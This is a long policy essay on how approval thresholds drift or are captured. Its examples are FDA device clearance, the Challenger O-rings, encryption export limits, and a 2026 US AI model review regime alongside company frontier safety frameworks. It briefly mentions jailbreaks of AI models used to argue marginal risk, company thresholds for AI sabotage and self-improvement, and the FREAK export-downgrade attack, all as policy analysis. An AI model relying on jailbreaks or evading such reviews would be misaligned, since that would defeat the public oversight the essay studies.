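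The calculation makes the strong assumptions that every device is worse than its predicate by the full 10 percent, that reviewers look back only one step, and that nobody notices and corrects the trend. With increases of 2 percent, ten steps would raise the risk by only 22 percent. If companies usually improved on the devices they copied, the risk would fall. GAO's 2009 study suggests that most steps are small. GAO reviewed 459 submission files and estimated that 86 percent of the devices the FDA cleared between 2005 and 2007 had the same technological characteristics as their predicates.

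A fixed ceiling would stop the growth, however large the steps or long the chain. If the FDA refused any device that failed in more than 6 of 100 patients, the first four steps in the table would pass and the fifth would not. Comparing every device with the first one as well as the previous one would also work, and with a 10 percent allowance it would hold failures to 4.4 per 100 patients. Unlike comparison with the previous device alone, a ceiling requires somebody to choose and defend the number 6, and reviewers would need evidence about each device's actual failure rate.

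### Tracing a device's ancestors

The best-known chain led to the ASR XL, a metal-on-metal hip implant made by DePuy. The FDA cleared it in July 2008 without a clinical study. Two months later, Australia's joint registry reported a high rate of repeat surgery among patients with the implant. By 2010 the registry for England and Wales put the five-year rate at about 13 percent, more than four times the rate for hip replacements in general. DePuy withdrew the implant worldwide that year.

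*The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant* (Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg, 2013) uses FDA documents to trace the ASR XL's predicates back more than five decades. It identifies 95 devices, including 52 different hip sockets or socket parts and 15 different femoral heads and sleeves. A company may claim equivalence to pieces of earlier devices, so a new implant can combine parts that surgeons have never used together. Some predicates are no longer used because they performed badly. A voluntarily recalled device can still serve as a predicate unless the FDA has formally removed it from the market or a court has found it adulterated or misbranded.

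The ASR XL was chosen for study because it had failed, so its history cannot show how often such chains produce bad devices. It does show that the 95 links in its chain gave no warning of the failure. Metal-on-metal hips were class III devices, and in 1990 Congress told the FDA to schedule premarket approval for every older type that was to stay in that class. At the end of 2012, 19 class III types could still use the 510(k) route.

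GAO's 2009 report measured how often companies used this exception. Of 342 class III submissions that the FDA reviewed through the 510(k) route in fiscal years 2003 to 2007, it cleared 228, or 67 percent. The cleared submissions covered 24 types of device and were more likely than lower-class submissions to involve implants, life-sustaining products or significant risk. By October 2008 the FDA had moved 4 types to a lower class, leaving 20 that could still avoid premarket approval. Officials told GAO that they intended to address the rest but gave no date.

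To see whether long chains are common, Zargar and Carr traced the ancestry of every surgical mesh that the FDA cleared from 2013 to 2015 (*The regulatory ancestral network of surgical meshes*, 2018). Surgeons use these meshes to support weak tissue, for instance in hernia repairs. The 77 new meshes descended from 400 earlier ones, with a median of 33 ancestors each. About 97 percent of the earlier meshes descended from six products on sale before 1976. One of those, Mersilene Mesh, had 183 descendants.

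Zargar and Carr found no public clinical data for any of the 11 meshes with the most descendants. The FDA may have seen evidence that it did not publish, since the summaries for many of the devices are missing. They also found that 12 of the 74 new meshes with known predicates descended from at least one of three meshes that companies had recalled for serious flaws in design or materials. This doesn't prove that the new meshes shared the flaws, because a designer may have copied a different feature.

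The recalled meshes had stayed on the market for three to five years, long enough for other companies to cite them as predicates. New meshes typically cited predicates about four and a half years old. A company could therefore copy a design before its long-term problems became visible, and later meshes could already have cited the copy by the time of the recall.

Devices can drift even if the standard for equivalence stays the same. If each device may differ from its predicate by 10 percent, that allowance can hold for decades while the latest device moves further from the first. *Mapping the genealogy of medical device predicates in the United States* compared the text of device descriptions and found no sign that the standard had changed since 2003. But it measured how closely each device resembles its predicate, so its finding doesn't rule out this kind of drift.

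None of these studies measured whether patients' risk rose from one generation to the next. The Institute of Medicine committee, which reviewed the route at the FDA's request, concluded that information on devices after their release was too poor to judge their safety. It also found that when the FDA first classified the pre-1976 devices, its advisory panels considered types of device without evaluating individual products. Many chains therefore begin with a product whose own safety and effectiveness the FDA never assessed.

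The committee recommended replacing the route for class II devices because comparing a device with any previously cleared one could not become a real test of safety and effectiveness. It acknowledged that nobody yet had enough information to design the replacement. According to O'Reilly, the device industry then lobbied against the committee's ideas, and in 2012 Congress ordered the FDA to withdraw guidance based on them.

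### What the recall records show

In a recall, a company corrects or removes a product. The FDA grades recalls by severity, and class I recalls are the most serious, even though class I devices are the least risky. *Use of Recalled Devices in New Device Authorizations* (JAMA, 2023) examined 156 devices that reached the market through the 510(k) route and had a class I recall between 2017 and 2021.

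The researchers could identify predicates for 127 of these devices, and 56 of the 127 (44 percent) had relied on a predicate with a class I recall. Companies had also used 104 of the 156 devices as predicates for 265 newer ones. Compared with matched controls, devices with a recalled predicate were 6.4 times as likely to have a class I recall themselves (95 percent confidence interval, 3.6 to 11.4).

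We would expect this if flaws pass down a chain, but there are other explanations. Some kinds of device are more dangerous than others, and a company with poor quality control may cite its own earlier products. Matching reduces these differences but may not remove them. The researchers also chose recalled devices as their starting points, so the 44 percent figure does not describe cleared devices in general.

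A larger study in the same issue, *Association Between Regulatory Submission Characteristics and Recalls of Medical Devices* (2023), covered 35,176 devices that the FDA cleared between 2003 and 2018. Of these, 93.9 percent cited no predicate with an ongoing recall. The 0.8 percent that cited predicates with three or more ongoing recalls had a recall probability 9.3 percentage points higher, against an average of 11.4 percent. Devices whose newest predicate was older were slightly less likely to be recalled. That fits the mesh findings, since faults in an older predicate have had more time to appear.

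### The case for comparison

Most cleared devices never have a serious recall. *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices* (Dubin, Simon and colleagues, 2021) followed 28,246 devices that the FDA cleared from 2008 to 2017. By the end of 2019, 10.7 percent had faced any recall, but only 0.8 percent had faced a class I recall, the most serious type. *Risk of Recall Among Plastic Surgery Devices* (Dhawan, Boric and colleagues, 2026) examined 3,194 devices and found that 6.2 percent had faced any recall and 0.3 percent a class I recall.

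Devices that had gone through premarket approval did worse. In Dubin's data, 27.1 percent had a recall and 5.2 percent a class I recall. After allowing for time on the market, their rate of class I recalls was 7.3 times that of cleared devices. The FDA reserves premarket approval for the riskiest devices, so this does not mean that approval makes them more dangerous. The finding does weaken a common criticism of the 510(k) route, however. Critics often cite a count by Zuckerman and colleagues, summarised in *How Does Medical Device Regulation Perform in the United States*, of 113 of the most serious recalls from 2005 to 2009, of which 80, or 71 percent, involved cleared devices. But *Substantial Equivalence Premarket Review* (Shapiro, 2014), which defends the 510(k) route as the right approach for most devices, reports that about 98 percent of devices that go through premarket review take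 it.

Clinical evidence gathered before release also has limits. RAPS's *Study highlights limits of premarket evaluation for identifying recalls* describes research on 193 high-risk devices with premarket approval. Most features of the devices and their trials did not predict serious recalls, and the researchers called for better monitoring after release.

Comparison is also much faster and cheaper. In 2009 the FDA aimed to decide 90 percent of 510(k) submissions within 90 days and 60 percent of original premarket approval applications within 180 days. A 510(k) review cost the agency about $18,200 in 2005, while a premarket approval review cost about $870,000. The FDA would learn very little from spending that much to review a new version of a familiar syringe.

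Recall counts may make the route look safer than it is, because they depend on someone noticing and reporting a problem. They can also understate how severe the problems are. The FDA's notice, *Class 2 Device Recall DEPUY ASR XL ACETABULAR CUP SYSTEM* (2011), puts the hip implant in the middle recall category, so studies of class I recalls leave out the route's most famous failure. Still, the Institute of Medicine committee did not believe that unsafe devices were a public health crisis, and it thought that years of use gave at least some confidence in older class II devices. The evidence supports the narrower criticism that comparison works badly for high-risk implants that companies copy before anyone knows how well they last, though it works reasonably well for simple products with long records.

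### Drift where written criteria exist

A written limit does not help much if people keep reinterpreting it. The sociologist Diane Vaughan described such a case in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), a study of the space shuttle that broke apart in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had escaped through a booster rocket joint that rubber O-rings were supposed to seal.

The original design allowed no damage to the O-rings. After the shuttle's second flight, in 1981, engineers found that hot gas had eroded one. They concluded that a ring could lose more material than that and still seal, so they accepted erosion within this margin. As later flights came back with more damage, they analysed it and accepted a wider range of damage as normal. In 1985, after a ring had failed to seal, NASA placed a formal constraint on further launches and then waived it for each flight.

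Vaughan called this process the "normalization of deviance". In her account, the engineers and managers mostly followed NASA's procedures and recorded their reasons. Each safe return seemed to confirm their previous judgement, so they gradually came to judge each flight against the last one instead of the original design. The night before the accident, the booster manufacturer's engineers argued against launching in the cold, but they had trouble proving that the risk exceeded what everyone had already accepted.

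Her explanation is disputed. The presidential commission that investigated the accident put more weight on poor communication and pressure to launch on schedule. Both explanations could be true, since pressure gives people a reason to accept the next small increase. The O-ring case shows that recording the reasons for each decision does not prevent drift if nobody compares the latest decision with the first.

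Drug approval is a less dramatic example. In *FDA Approval and Regulation of Pharmaceuticals, 1983–2018* (2020), Darrow, Avorn and Kesselheim found that the share of new drug approvals supported by at least two pivotal trials, the main studies of whether a drug works, fell from 81 percent in 1995–1997 to 53 percent in 2015–2017. The law required "substantial evidence" throughout this period.

Part of this change was an open decision. In 1997 Congress confirmed that the FDA could accept one adequate and well-controlled trial together with other confirming evidence, but it did not decide how common single-trial approvals should become. More of the newer drugs also treated cancers or rare diseases, for which a second trial may be slow or hard to justify. The usual amount of evidence fell a long way while the legal standard remained "substantial evidence". The figures do not show that newer drugs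 are less likely to work, however, because the median number of patients in the trials behind an approval hardly changed.

### Comparing AI models with other AI models

Reviewers who judge an AI model by its marginal risk also need a baseline. In June, Anthropic used existing models as its baseline when it argued that weaker models could do what Amazon's jailbreak had made Fable 5 do. If every release becomes part of the baseline for the next, AI review could produce the same kind of chain as device review.

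Suppose the strongest model on sale completes 20 of 200 difficult intrusion tasks, and the review office clears any new model that completes at most 10% more tasks than the current best. After ten releases that each reached this limit, the best model would complete about 52 tasks. If a new model came out every two months, this would take 20 months. At the pace of the surgical meshes, ten generations would take about 45 years, leaving far more time for problems to appear.

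AI models differ from devices in one important way that makes marginal risk a better argument for approving them. A bad hip implant harms the patients who receive it, even if equally bad ones are already on sale. But an attacker who already has a capable AI model may gain almost nothing from a second one that can do the same things. Refusing the second model would then hurt its developer and customers without making anyone much safer.

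The comparison with an existing model works only if attackers can actually use that model for the same purpose, at a similar price and with similar effort. A developer free to choose its comparison could pick a rival with poor safeguards, much as a device company can choose a weak predicate. If the office accepted as its baseline the two models that FAR.AI had jailbroken so cheaply, the worst safeguards on the market would become the standard for everyone else. Some companies' safety policies carry a similar risk, because they allow a company to weaken its protections after a rival releases a comparable model without such protections.

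The baseline is also partly under a government's control. If Larch defends Heron by pointing to a rival's model, and the rival defends its model by pointing to Heron, each argument is correct as long as both stay on sale. A government that could restrict both would face a different choice, because together they may add a great deal of risk. It can't restrict an open-weight model that people have already downloaded, so it makes sense to count that model in the baseline as a permanent part of what attackers have.

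To limit drift while keeping the useful part of the comparison, the review office could separately measure what Heron adds to the models now available and what it lets an attacker do compared with a fixed reference, such as a skilled person using the tools available on 1 January 2026. The second result would need a ceiling, for the same reason the hip implants did. To keep measuring the total, the office would also have to keep some of its test tasks secret and unchanged, and include tasks too hard for any current model.

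A fixed reference would become outdated, as the 1976 baseline did. Defenders will repair many of the flaws that an attacker could exploit in early 2026, so a capability that was alarming then may be harmless later. The office might have good reason to raise its ceiling from 30 tasks to 40. If it did so in a dated decision that gave its reasons, people who thought 40 was too high would at least know when the ceiling changed and whom to argue with.

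## Who ends up setting the threshold? Encryption exports and the question of capture

Until 1992, US officials decided case by case which encryption products companies could export, without publishing a limit on how strong a product could be. They then agreed with the software industry on a 40-bit key limit for mass-market programs. A fixed limit prevents the step-by-step drift that can happen in device review, but it may suit the people who chose it better than it suits everyone else.

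### Licences without a stated limit

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. US law treated it as a weapon, so exporters needed a licence from the State Department, which took advice from the NSA. The agency intercepts foreign communications, and strong encryption makes that harder. According to the National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), the controls were meant to delay the spread of strong encryption abroad and to let the government monitor and influence what companies were developing.

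A company refused a licence might never learn why, because some of the reasons were classified. It had no independent body to appeal to, and officials could take as long as they needed. The NSA usually dealt with a formal application within a few weeks, but only because most of the bargaining over a product's design happened before the company applied. The agency would discuss a design early on but generally not promise a licence for a product that did not yet exist.

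Officials developed consistent habits. They usually let banks and US-controlled firms export stronger encryption for their own use, but they never wrote this into the regulations. Government contacts told one company that approval would be a "rubber-stamp" matter, but more than a year later it was still waiting. Another company removed all the encryption from a product, including log-in features that the rules would have allowed. These habits were a kind of precedent, but companies could not rely on the earlier decisions because they could not read them.

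### The 1992 agreement

After the Soviet Union collapsed, US allies dropped their bans on encryption exports, and Representative Mel Levine introduced a bill to allow the export of any commercially available encryption program. According to Reason's *Code Words* (1992), the NSA then agreed to a compromise. Under a deal of 17 July 1992 between the Bush administration and the Software Publishers Association, mass-market programs could qualify for easier export if they used RC2 or RC4, two ciphers that the California firm RSA Data Security licensed to other companies. The industry could also meet the NSA twice a year to ask for looser rules.

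The State Department required that a program's key have no more than 40 bits, that any public-key method used to exchange keys be no stronger than 512 bits, and that users be unable to alter the encryption. To check a program, the department sent the company test data and a random key. If the program produced the right scrambled text, it qualified automatically for the Commerce Department's more lenient controls, under which the government reviewed a product only once.

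This was a real acceptance threshold with a test, although a product passed if its encryption was weak enough. The conditions appeared in a State Department newsletter instead of the Federal Register, so the department could change them without inviting public comment.

Nobody seems to have calculated the 40-bit limit on encryption exports. Garfinkel reported in *NSA allows encryption* that 40 bits was the most the NSA would accept. The National Research Council looked for an analytical basis for the limit, could not find one, and concluded that it was most likely a political compromise among all the parties.

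### The cost of trying every key

An attacker without the key can try every possible key until the message makes sense. A key is a string of ones and zeros, so each extra bit doubles the number of possibilities. A 40-bit key has 2⁴⁰ values, or about 1.1 trillion. A 56-bit key, the length used in the government's own Data Encryption Standard, has 2⁵⁶, or about 72 quadrillion, so searching them all takes 65,536 times as much work as for a 40-bit key.

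A 40-bit key offered little protection even in 1992. The estimate then was that a computer running 100 million instructions per second would need a year to break one. A software director at the computer company NeXT told Garfinkel that a few hundred of its workstations could do it in a day.

Public demonstrations followed. In the summer of 1995 Damien Doligez, a researcher at the French institute INRIA, took eight days to decrypt a message sent with Netscape's web browser, using about 120 workstations and a few parallel computers. In January 1996 a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology did the same in equal time with a single graphics computer that cost $83,000. At that machine's speed of 830,000 keys per second, trying every 40-bit key would take 15 days, and trying every 56-bit key about 2,750 years. But in 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group,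 built a specialised machine for about $250,000 that found a 56-bit key in less than three days.

The student's computer was roughly 24 times as fast as the one in the 1992 estimate. The limit would have had to rise to about 45 bits by 1996 to keep the search at a year. It stayed at 40, so the protection it allowed kept shrinking, though no one had decided to reduce it. The effect of a numerical threshold can shift in this way as technology changes. If a reviewer of AI models allowed a fixed number of successful attacks, the same problem would arise as attackers' tools improved.

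### From 40 bits to no limit

The software industry tried again in 1993, when Representative Maria Cantwell introduced a bill to relax the controls. According to the cryptographer Bruce Schneier in *Applied Cryptography, Second Edition*, the House Intelligence Committee deleted it from a larger export bill after a massive lobbying effort by the NSA. The limit rose in stages over the next seven years.

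| Date | What companies could export |
|---|---|
| July 1992 | Mass-market software with 40-bit RC2 or RC4 keys |
| December 1996 | 56-bit products, if the exporter promised to build or sell "recoverable" encryption, whose keys the authorities could obtain |
| 1998 | 56-bit products after a single technical review, with no promise about recovery |
| January 2000 | Products of any key length to most customers, after a technical review |

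In late 1996 President Clinton also moved control of non-military encryption from the State Department to the Commerce Department. The 1998 change applied everywhere except seven countries on the US list of state sponsors of terrorism, according to FindLaw's *Summary of Encryption Policy Update*. In 1999 the Commerce Department issued draft rules for the last step. It broadened parts of the draft after companies, privacy groups and internet advocates criticised it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls*.

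The government continued to review encryption after 2000. The Commerce Department's *2001 Foreign Policy Report* (2001) lists advance review of products as one of the three principles of the new policy, along with reports after export and licences for sales of strong encryption to foreign governments and military organisations. For most sales, officials had given up the strength limit but kept the right to look at a product first. Executive Order 14409 similarly gives officials an early look at AI models without setting a pass mark.

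### What the limit left behind

The 40-bit limit applied only to exports, but it also weakened products inside the United States because companies did not want to develop, sell and support two versions of each product. Netscape sold a browser with strong encryption in American shops, but most Americans used the downloadable version, which was limited to 40-bit keys because foreigners could download it too. Microsoft shipped Windows NT 4 worldwide with a 40-bit module, which American customers could replace but often would not. The National Research Council concluded that the controls had reduced the strength of many products available at home.

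Some of that weakness outlasted the law by fifteen years. Web servers had supported "export-grade" encryption so that foreign browsers could connect, and many still supported it in 2015, when researchers published two ways to exploit it.

In the first attack, called FREAK ("Factoring RSA Export Keys"), an attacker who could intercept a connection changed the browser's request for normal encryption into a request for the export kind. A server that still supported the old mode replied with a 512-bit public key, which several popular browsers accepted because of bugs. The attacker could then compute the private key with about $100 of rented computing power and read or alter the traffic. When the researchers announced the attack in March, more than a third of web servers with browser-trusted certificates were vulnerable.

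Logjam, announced in May, attacked a different method of agreeing on keys, Diffie–Hellman. It exploited a flaw in the connection protocol itself, so even a browser without bugs could be vulnerable. Most of the affected servers used the same 512-bit prime number. After a week of calculations for that prime, the researchers could break an individual connection in about a minute.

Both attacks depended on the old 512-bit limit for exchanging keys, not on the 40-bit limit that had attracted most attention. Researchers found the flaws, and no large theft is publicly known to have relied on them. The officials who set the limits in 1992 had weighed foreign intelligence against American sales, but some of the people left exposed went online long after the limits had gone. A reviewer who makes companies build a weakness into a product cannot assume that repealing the rule will remove it.

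### Bernstein and unlimited discretion

Daniel Bernstein was a mathematics graduate student at Berkeley when he wrote an encryption program called Snuffle. In 1992 he asked the State Department whether he could publish it, and officials told him he needed an arms export licence. He sued in 1995. A federal judge in California ruled for him in 1996, and again in 1997 after the Commerce Department took over the controls.

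On 6 May 1999, in *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice*, a panel of the federal appeals court for the western states ruled two to one that requiring a licence to publish encryption source code was a prior restraint. This meant that the author needed the government's permission before speaking. The majority reasoned that cryptographers use source code, the human-readable form of a program, to express scientific ideas. American courts accept prior restraints only with strict protections, including firm time limits, prompt review by a judge, and standards that limit what officials may consider. The export rules let officials refuse a licence whenever they found an export inconsistent with national security or foreign policy interests, which the majority said gave them "boundless discretion".

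On 30 September 1999 the appeals court agreed to rehear the case before a larger panel and withdrew the May opinion, so it binds no court. The government relaxed its rules in January 2000, before the larger panel had ruled, and a lower court dismissed what was left of the case in 2003. The lawsuit may have encouraged the government to relax the rules, since officials announced the change four months after losing in the appeals court. But they were also under pressure from industry and faced a growing supply of foreign encryption, so we cannot tell from the timing alone which mattered most.

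Even if the opinion had survived, it would give AI developers only limited help. The majority stressed that it was not treating all software as speech, and a model's parameters are billions of numbers that nobody reads for their ideas. But the majority's objection to the export rules does not depend on cryptography. A rule that lets an official refuse anything that conflicts with "national security" identifies the concern without defining how much risk is too much. Lutnick's June letter to Anthropic gave even less guidance on what an applicant would have to prove.

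### What counts as capture

The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries usually obtain regulation for their own benefit. Suppose a rule costs each of 100 million people $2 a year and brings five companies $40 million each. The companies will hire lobbyists and contribute to campaigns, while hardly anyone will fight over $2. One of Stigler's examples was the truck weight limits that American states set in the early 1930s. He found that the limits tended to be higher where farmers, an organised group, owned more trucks.

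If regulation generally works this way, almost any rule that an industry likes will look like capture. Daniel Carpenter, the historian of the FDA, and David Moss, a historian of economic policy, set a stricter test in their 2014 book *Preventing Regulatory Capture*. Someone who alleges capture has to do three things:

- describe the public interest in the matter, clearly enough that others can dispute the description
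- show that policy moved away from it and towards the interest of the industry
- show that the industry intended this and acted in a way that could plausibly have caused it

Carpenter and Moss also distinguish strong capture, where the public would be better off without the regulation, from weak capture, where special interests reduce its value but it still does some good. Repeal might fix strong capture, but a weakly captured review is still worth repairing.

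Their test is about industries, but AI review could also go wrong if a security agency or a political leader controlled it. The same three steps can be used in those cases, with different evidence.

| Who shapes the criteria | What they could gain | Evidence that would count |
|---|---|---|
| A regulated firm | Easier approval, or rules that its rivals cannot easily meet | The firm's wording in the final criteria, and proof that the wording harms the public |
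| A security agency | Better intelligence and early knowledge of new products | Decisions that protect the agency's mission at a larger cost to everyone else |
| A political leader | Favours for allies, or control over bad news | Altered findings, or different decisions on models with similar test results |

### Who captured the 40-bit limit?

There is no good public evidence that RSA Data Security, the most obvious firm to suspect, sought a weak limit or caused one. It certainly benefited from the 1992 deal, which approved two ciphers, both RSA's own. Any company that wanted the easier treatment had to buy a licence from RSA. But the NSA already knew one of the ciphers, RC2. The software company Lotus had paid for its development because it wanted a cipher that it could export, and the agency had evaluated the design and suggested changes. RSA's president, Jim Bidzos, also spoke openly to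 Garfinkel about how someone could break a 40-bit message. The software industry as a whole wanted a higher limit than it got.

The evidence about the NSA's intentions is much better. The agency set the 40-bit maximum and lobbied against the Cantwell bill. The National Research Council recounts that, years earlier, an NSA employee had unofficially warned conference organisers that a talk by Stanford researchers on public-key cryptography could break export law. The researchers consulted their university's lawyers and gave the talk anyway. Banisar's *Stopping Science* describes an NSA-led effort since the Second World War to limit public cryptography so that the government could keep monitoring communications.

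That satisfies the third step of the test, with the agency in place of the industry. The first two steps are harder to establish, because intercepting the messages of hostile governments is also in the public interest. The National Research Council agreed with the NSA's supporters that the controls had slowed the use of encryption worldwide, though major powers had strong encryption of their own. To show that 40 bits was the wrong number, someone would have to compare the value of the intercepted messages with the harm to everyone who used weak products, and outsiders had no access to information about the messages' value. The record does show that the agency with the most to lose from strong encryption had the most influence over the limit, and that no independent body made the comparison in public before the limit took effect.

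Executive Order 14409 puts the NSA in a somewhat similar position, because the agency's director sets the classified level of cyber ability at which a model becomes eligible for review. A model that finds flaws in software is useful both to people who want to repair them and to an agency that wants to break into foreign computers. The NSA is a straightforward choice because few other parts of the government know as much about cyberattacks. No public evidence suggests that it has set the level for its own convenience, but the encryption history is a reason to have someone else check the level.

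### Who saw the AI framework first

On 4 August 2026, the White House showed its unpublished framework for reviewing AI models to a group of technology companies. Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic attended, along with "a variety of smaller companies". Stan (2026), citing Semafor, reported in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that smaller and open-source developers were generally left out of the conversations. Both reports could be true if a few small companies attended but most did not.

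More than 25 organisations from the left and the right then asked the White House to publish the text, arguing that the secrecy favours the largest developers. *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026) first reported the request. *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reports that two Democratic senators asked administration officials in October about the industry's influence on the framework.

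Companies that have seen the framework's text could have a real advantage. Suppose Larch has read it and a start-up called Alder has not. Larch can plan its release date around the review, choose its early customers with the rules in mind, and tell investors what to expect. Alder has to guess at the rules or pay a former official to do so. Open-source developers may be harmed less, because the framework reportedly does not apply to at least some of their models.

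The meeting has an ordinary explanation. The review is voluntary, so the White House had to persuade the developers of the most capable models to take part, and it could hardly do that without telling them what was involved. Agencies often consult companies, and SiliconANGLE's *White House invites AI companies to review its new AI safety framework* (2026) describes the meeting as that kind of consultation. The FDA also heard mainly from drug companies in 1970, but it had published its proposal, so a professor of pharmacology could comment too.

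It is also unclear whether the companies could still change anything. An official had told reporters the day before that the framework was final, but Forlini described the meeting as a review of "the current draft" and noted that its status was uncertain. If the text was final, the meeting gave the companies early knowledge but no influence, though they may have influenced the text earlier. If it was a draft, the important evidence would be the versions from before and after 4 August and any comments the companies sent. The records Protect Democracy is seeking might include them. Without them, the meeting shows unequal access, but the second and third steps of the capture test remain unproven.

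### When companies write the criteria

Leading developers also drafted the jailbreak scale that is now with the Frontier Model Forum, and it favours the marginal-risk argument that Anthropic made for Fable 5. The companies had good reason to draft it themselves, because they see most of the jailbreaks and nobody else had produced an agreed scale. No government is known to have adopted it as a test for release. Until one does, the scale has not changed public policy, so it is not an example of capture, although it could become part of one.

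A draft law from Anthropic would have more direct effects. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarises Politico's account of the confidential text. Under the bill, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would periodically examine developers and their models, and report any imminent risk within 72 hours of finishing an assessment. Developers could pay the evaluators if the payment did not depend on the results. The bill would also override some state laws on AI.

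This would give the United States a published threshold for blocking a model, which it now lacks. It would also suit Anthropic. Under such a law, the Commerce Department would have had to show that a disaster of that size was imminent, so it would probably have struggled to justify its June order against Fable 5. An official who feared what the next jailbreak might expose would have had to wait for better evidence.

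Anthropic's spokesperson said that the draft contains proposals the company had been making to lawmakers since June. Politico noted that the language mirrors California's AI laws, including SB 53, so the numbers look less like a company's invention. But SB 53 uses them to define the catastrophic risks that developers must plan for and report on, while the draft would use them to limit when the government may act. A threshold that is reasonable for deciding which risks need a plan may be much too high for deciding when to stop a release, since forty deaths would fall below it.

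ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) reported that technology executives were publicly calling for AI rules in September. This proves neither public spirit nor bad faith. In Stigler's theory, companies often ask for regulation, and an executive who sincerely fears a catastrophe and one who wants a single lenient federal law would both ask Congress to act. Anthropic's draft shows that the company tried to influence the criteria. But Congress has not passed the bill, and whether it would harm the public depends on what would happen without it. It might be worse than a strict licensing law but could be better than voluntary reviews and sudden export letters.

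### The independence of the testing centre

The Commerce Department's testing centre, now called CAISSI, would be an obvious target for political influence because its findings could embarrass a company or the president. In November 2026, two former officials told the Associated Press that its staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. ABC News carried the story as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), which also reported critics' fears that the government might alter or mute the centre's findings to please the technology industry.

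According to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which relayed a report by The Information, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited two White House officials about six months before October to help manage the centre: Michael Kratsios, who directs the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. Three of the centre's senior officials were to move to the White House and report to them.

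These two men's offices had asked OpenAI in June to limit the release of GPT-5.6, and Cairncross was reportedly among the officials who told the centre to pause its public reports. Testers whose superiors have already taken a position on a model may find it awkward to report that the model is safer or more dangerous than those superiors have suggested, even if no one orders them to change a result.

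The centre is also poorly placed to resist pressure. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. In April the government hired a director and dismissed him within days. His successor resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been filling in since. The centre also depends on the companies it examines for access to their models, and Anthropic has promised to supply staff and computing power for joint research. That help may be necessary for good testing, but it gives the centre a reason to stay on good terms with the company.

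A White House official gave The Information a more practical reason for the move, saying that poor coordination with the Commerce Department had shown the need to bring the centre's leaders closer to decisions about AI. That is plausible, because a laboratory is no use if nobody reads its reports. Some people quoted by the Associated Press thought that being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and perhaps more money. OpenAI had asked policymakers to give the centre more funding and support, which does not look like an attempt to weaken it. But a large developer might also prefer one federal tester to several state ones.

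No public evidence shows that a White House official has changed a test result, or that a company with political friends has received an easier review. The cases of June 2026 cannot show whether favouritism played a part, because Fable 5 had a reported jailbreak and GPT-5.6 did not, which gave officials another reason to treat them differently. Outsiders cannot look for a better comparison while the centre withholds its results for American models. The centre could make later tampering easier to detect by giving a dated copy of each finding to an inspector general or a congressional committee before any White House official sees it. An investigator could then compare what the testers wrote with what officials did, even if the findings stayed secret.

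## Do AI companies' own capability thresholds fill the gap?

The US government has published no pass-fail criteria for powerful AI models, but the companies that build them have published their own rules. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the AI-testing nonprofit METR, compares the policies of 12 companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Most describe capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which a company says it will apply stronger protections. These thresholds are more specific than anything the government has made public, but they mainly determine when a company must add safeguards. The company's own executives still judge whether those safeguards are good enough.

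### How a company framework works

A typical framework has a capability threshold, tests that indicate whether a model has reached it, a requirement for safeguards above it, and someone who decides whether the safeguards are sufficient. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers abilities that could lead to severe harm, which it defines as thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. It tracks abilities in three areas, each with a High level and a Critical level: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement.

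In biology and chemistry, a model reaches High if it gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. Testing this by having novices build weapons would be unacceptable, so OpenAI uses laboratory questions. For each set of questions, it picks a score, called an indicative threshold, that suggests the model may have reached High. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for a model released on 3 September, reports four such tests.

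| Test | Indicative threshold | Astra's score | Score if refusals count as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 322 questions on virology experiments | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| 108 questions on errors in published lab procedures | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| 60 questions on practical know-how | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| 156 questions on errors in unpublished procedures | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

The thresholds come from the scores of human experts. OpenAI trains its models to refuse some dangerous questions, so it counts refusals as correct answers to get a cautious upper estimate. By that measure Astra passed three of the four thresholds, and OpenAI treated it as High.

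OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, decides the rating by reviewing the scores along with other evidence. It may conclude that the model has reached the level, conclude that it has not, or ask for more tests. A model rated High then needs safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before release. The group advises whether the safeguards meet that standard, the company's leadership makes the decision, and a board committee oversees the process.

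OpenAI's indicative thresholds resemble the 30 exercises that triggered Heron's review. But the framework has no equivalent of the 5 percent limit that Heron then had to meet, because it puts no figure on "sufficiently minimize". *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical analysis of the 2025 version, found that version better organised than its predecessor, but said that it "isn't much of a commitment" because its sections on safeguards generally did not specify a level of assurance.

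### Where three frameworks rely on judgement

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) divide the work in a similar way.

| | Anthropic, version 3.4 (July 2026) | OpenAI, version 2 (April 2025) | Google DeepMind, version 3.1 (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholds | Help with known chemical or biological weapons; help with new ones; AI systems in a position to commit sabotage; automated research | High and Critical levels in three areas | Critical Capability Levels, with lower "tracked" levels in some areas |
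| Most measurable part | AI progress at double its earlier rate, for reasons that plausibly include automated research | Scores on tests; for self-improvement, a new model generation in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 | Early-warning tests |
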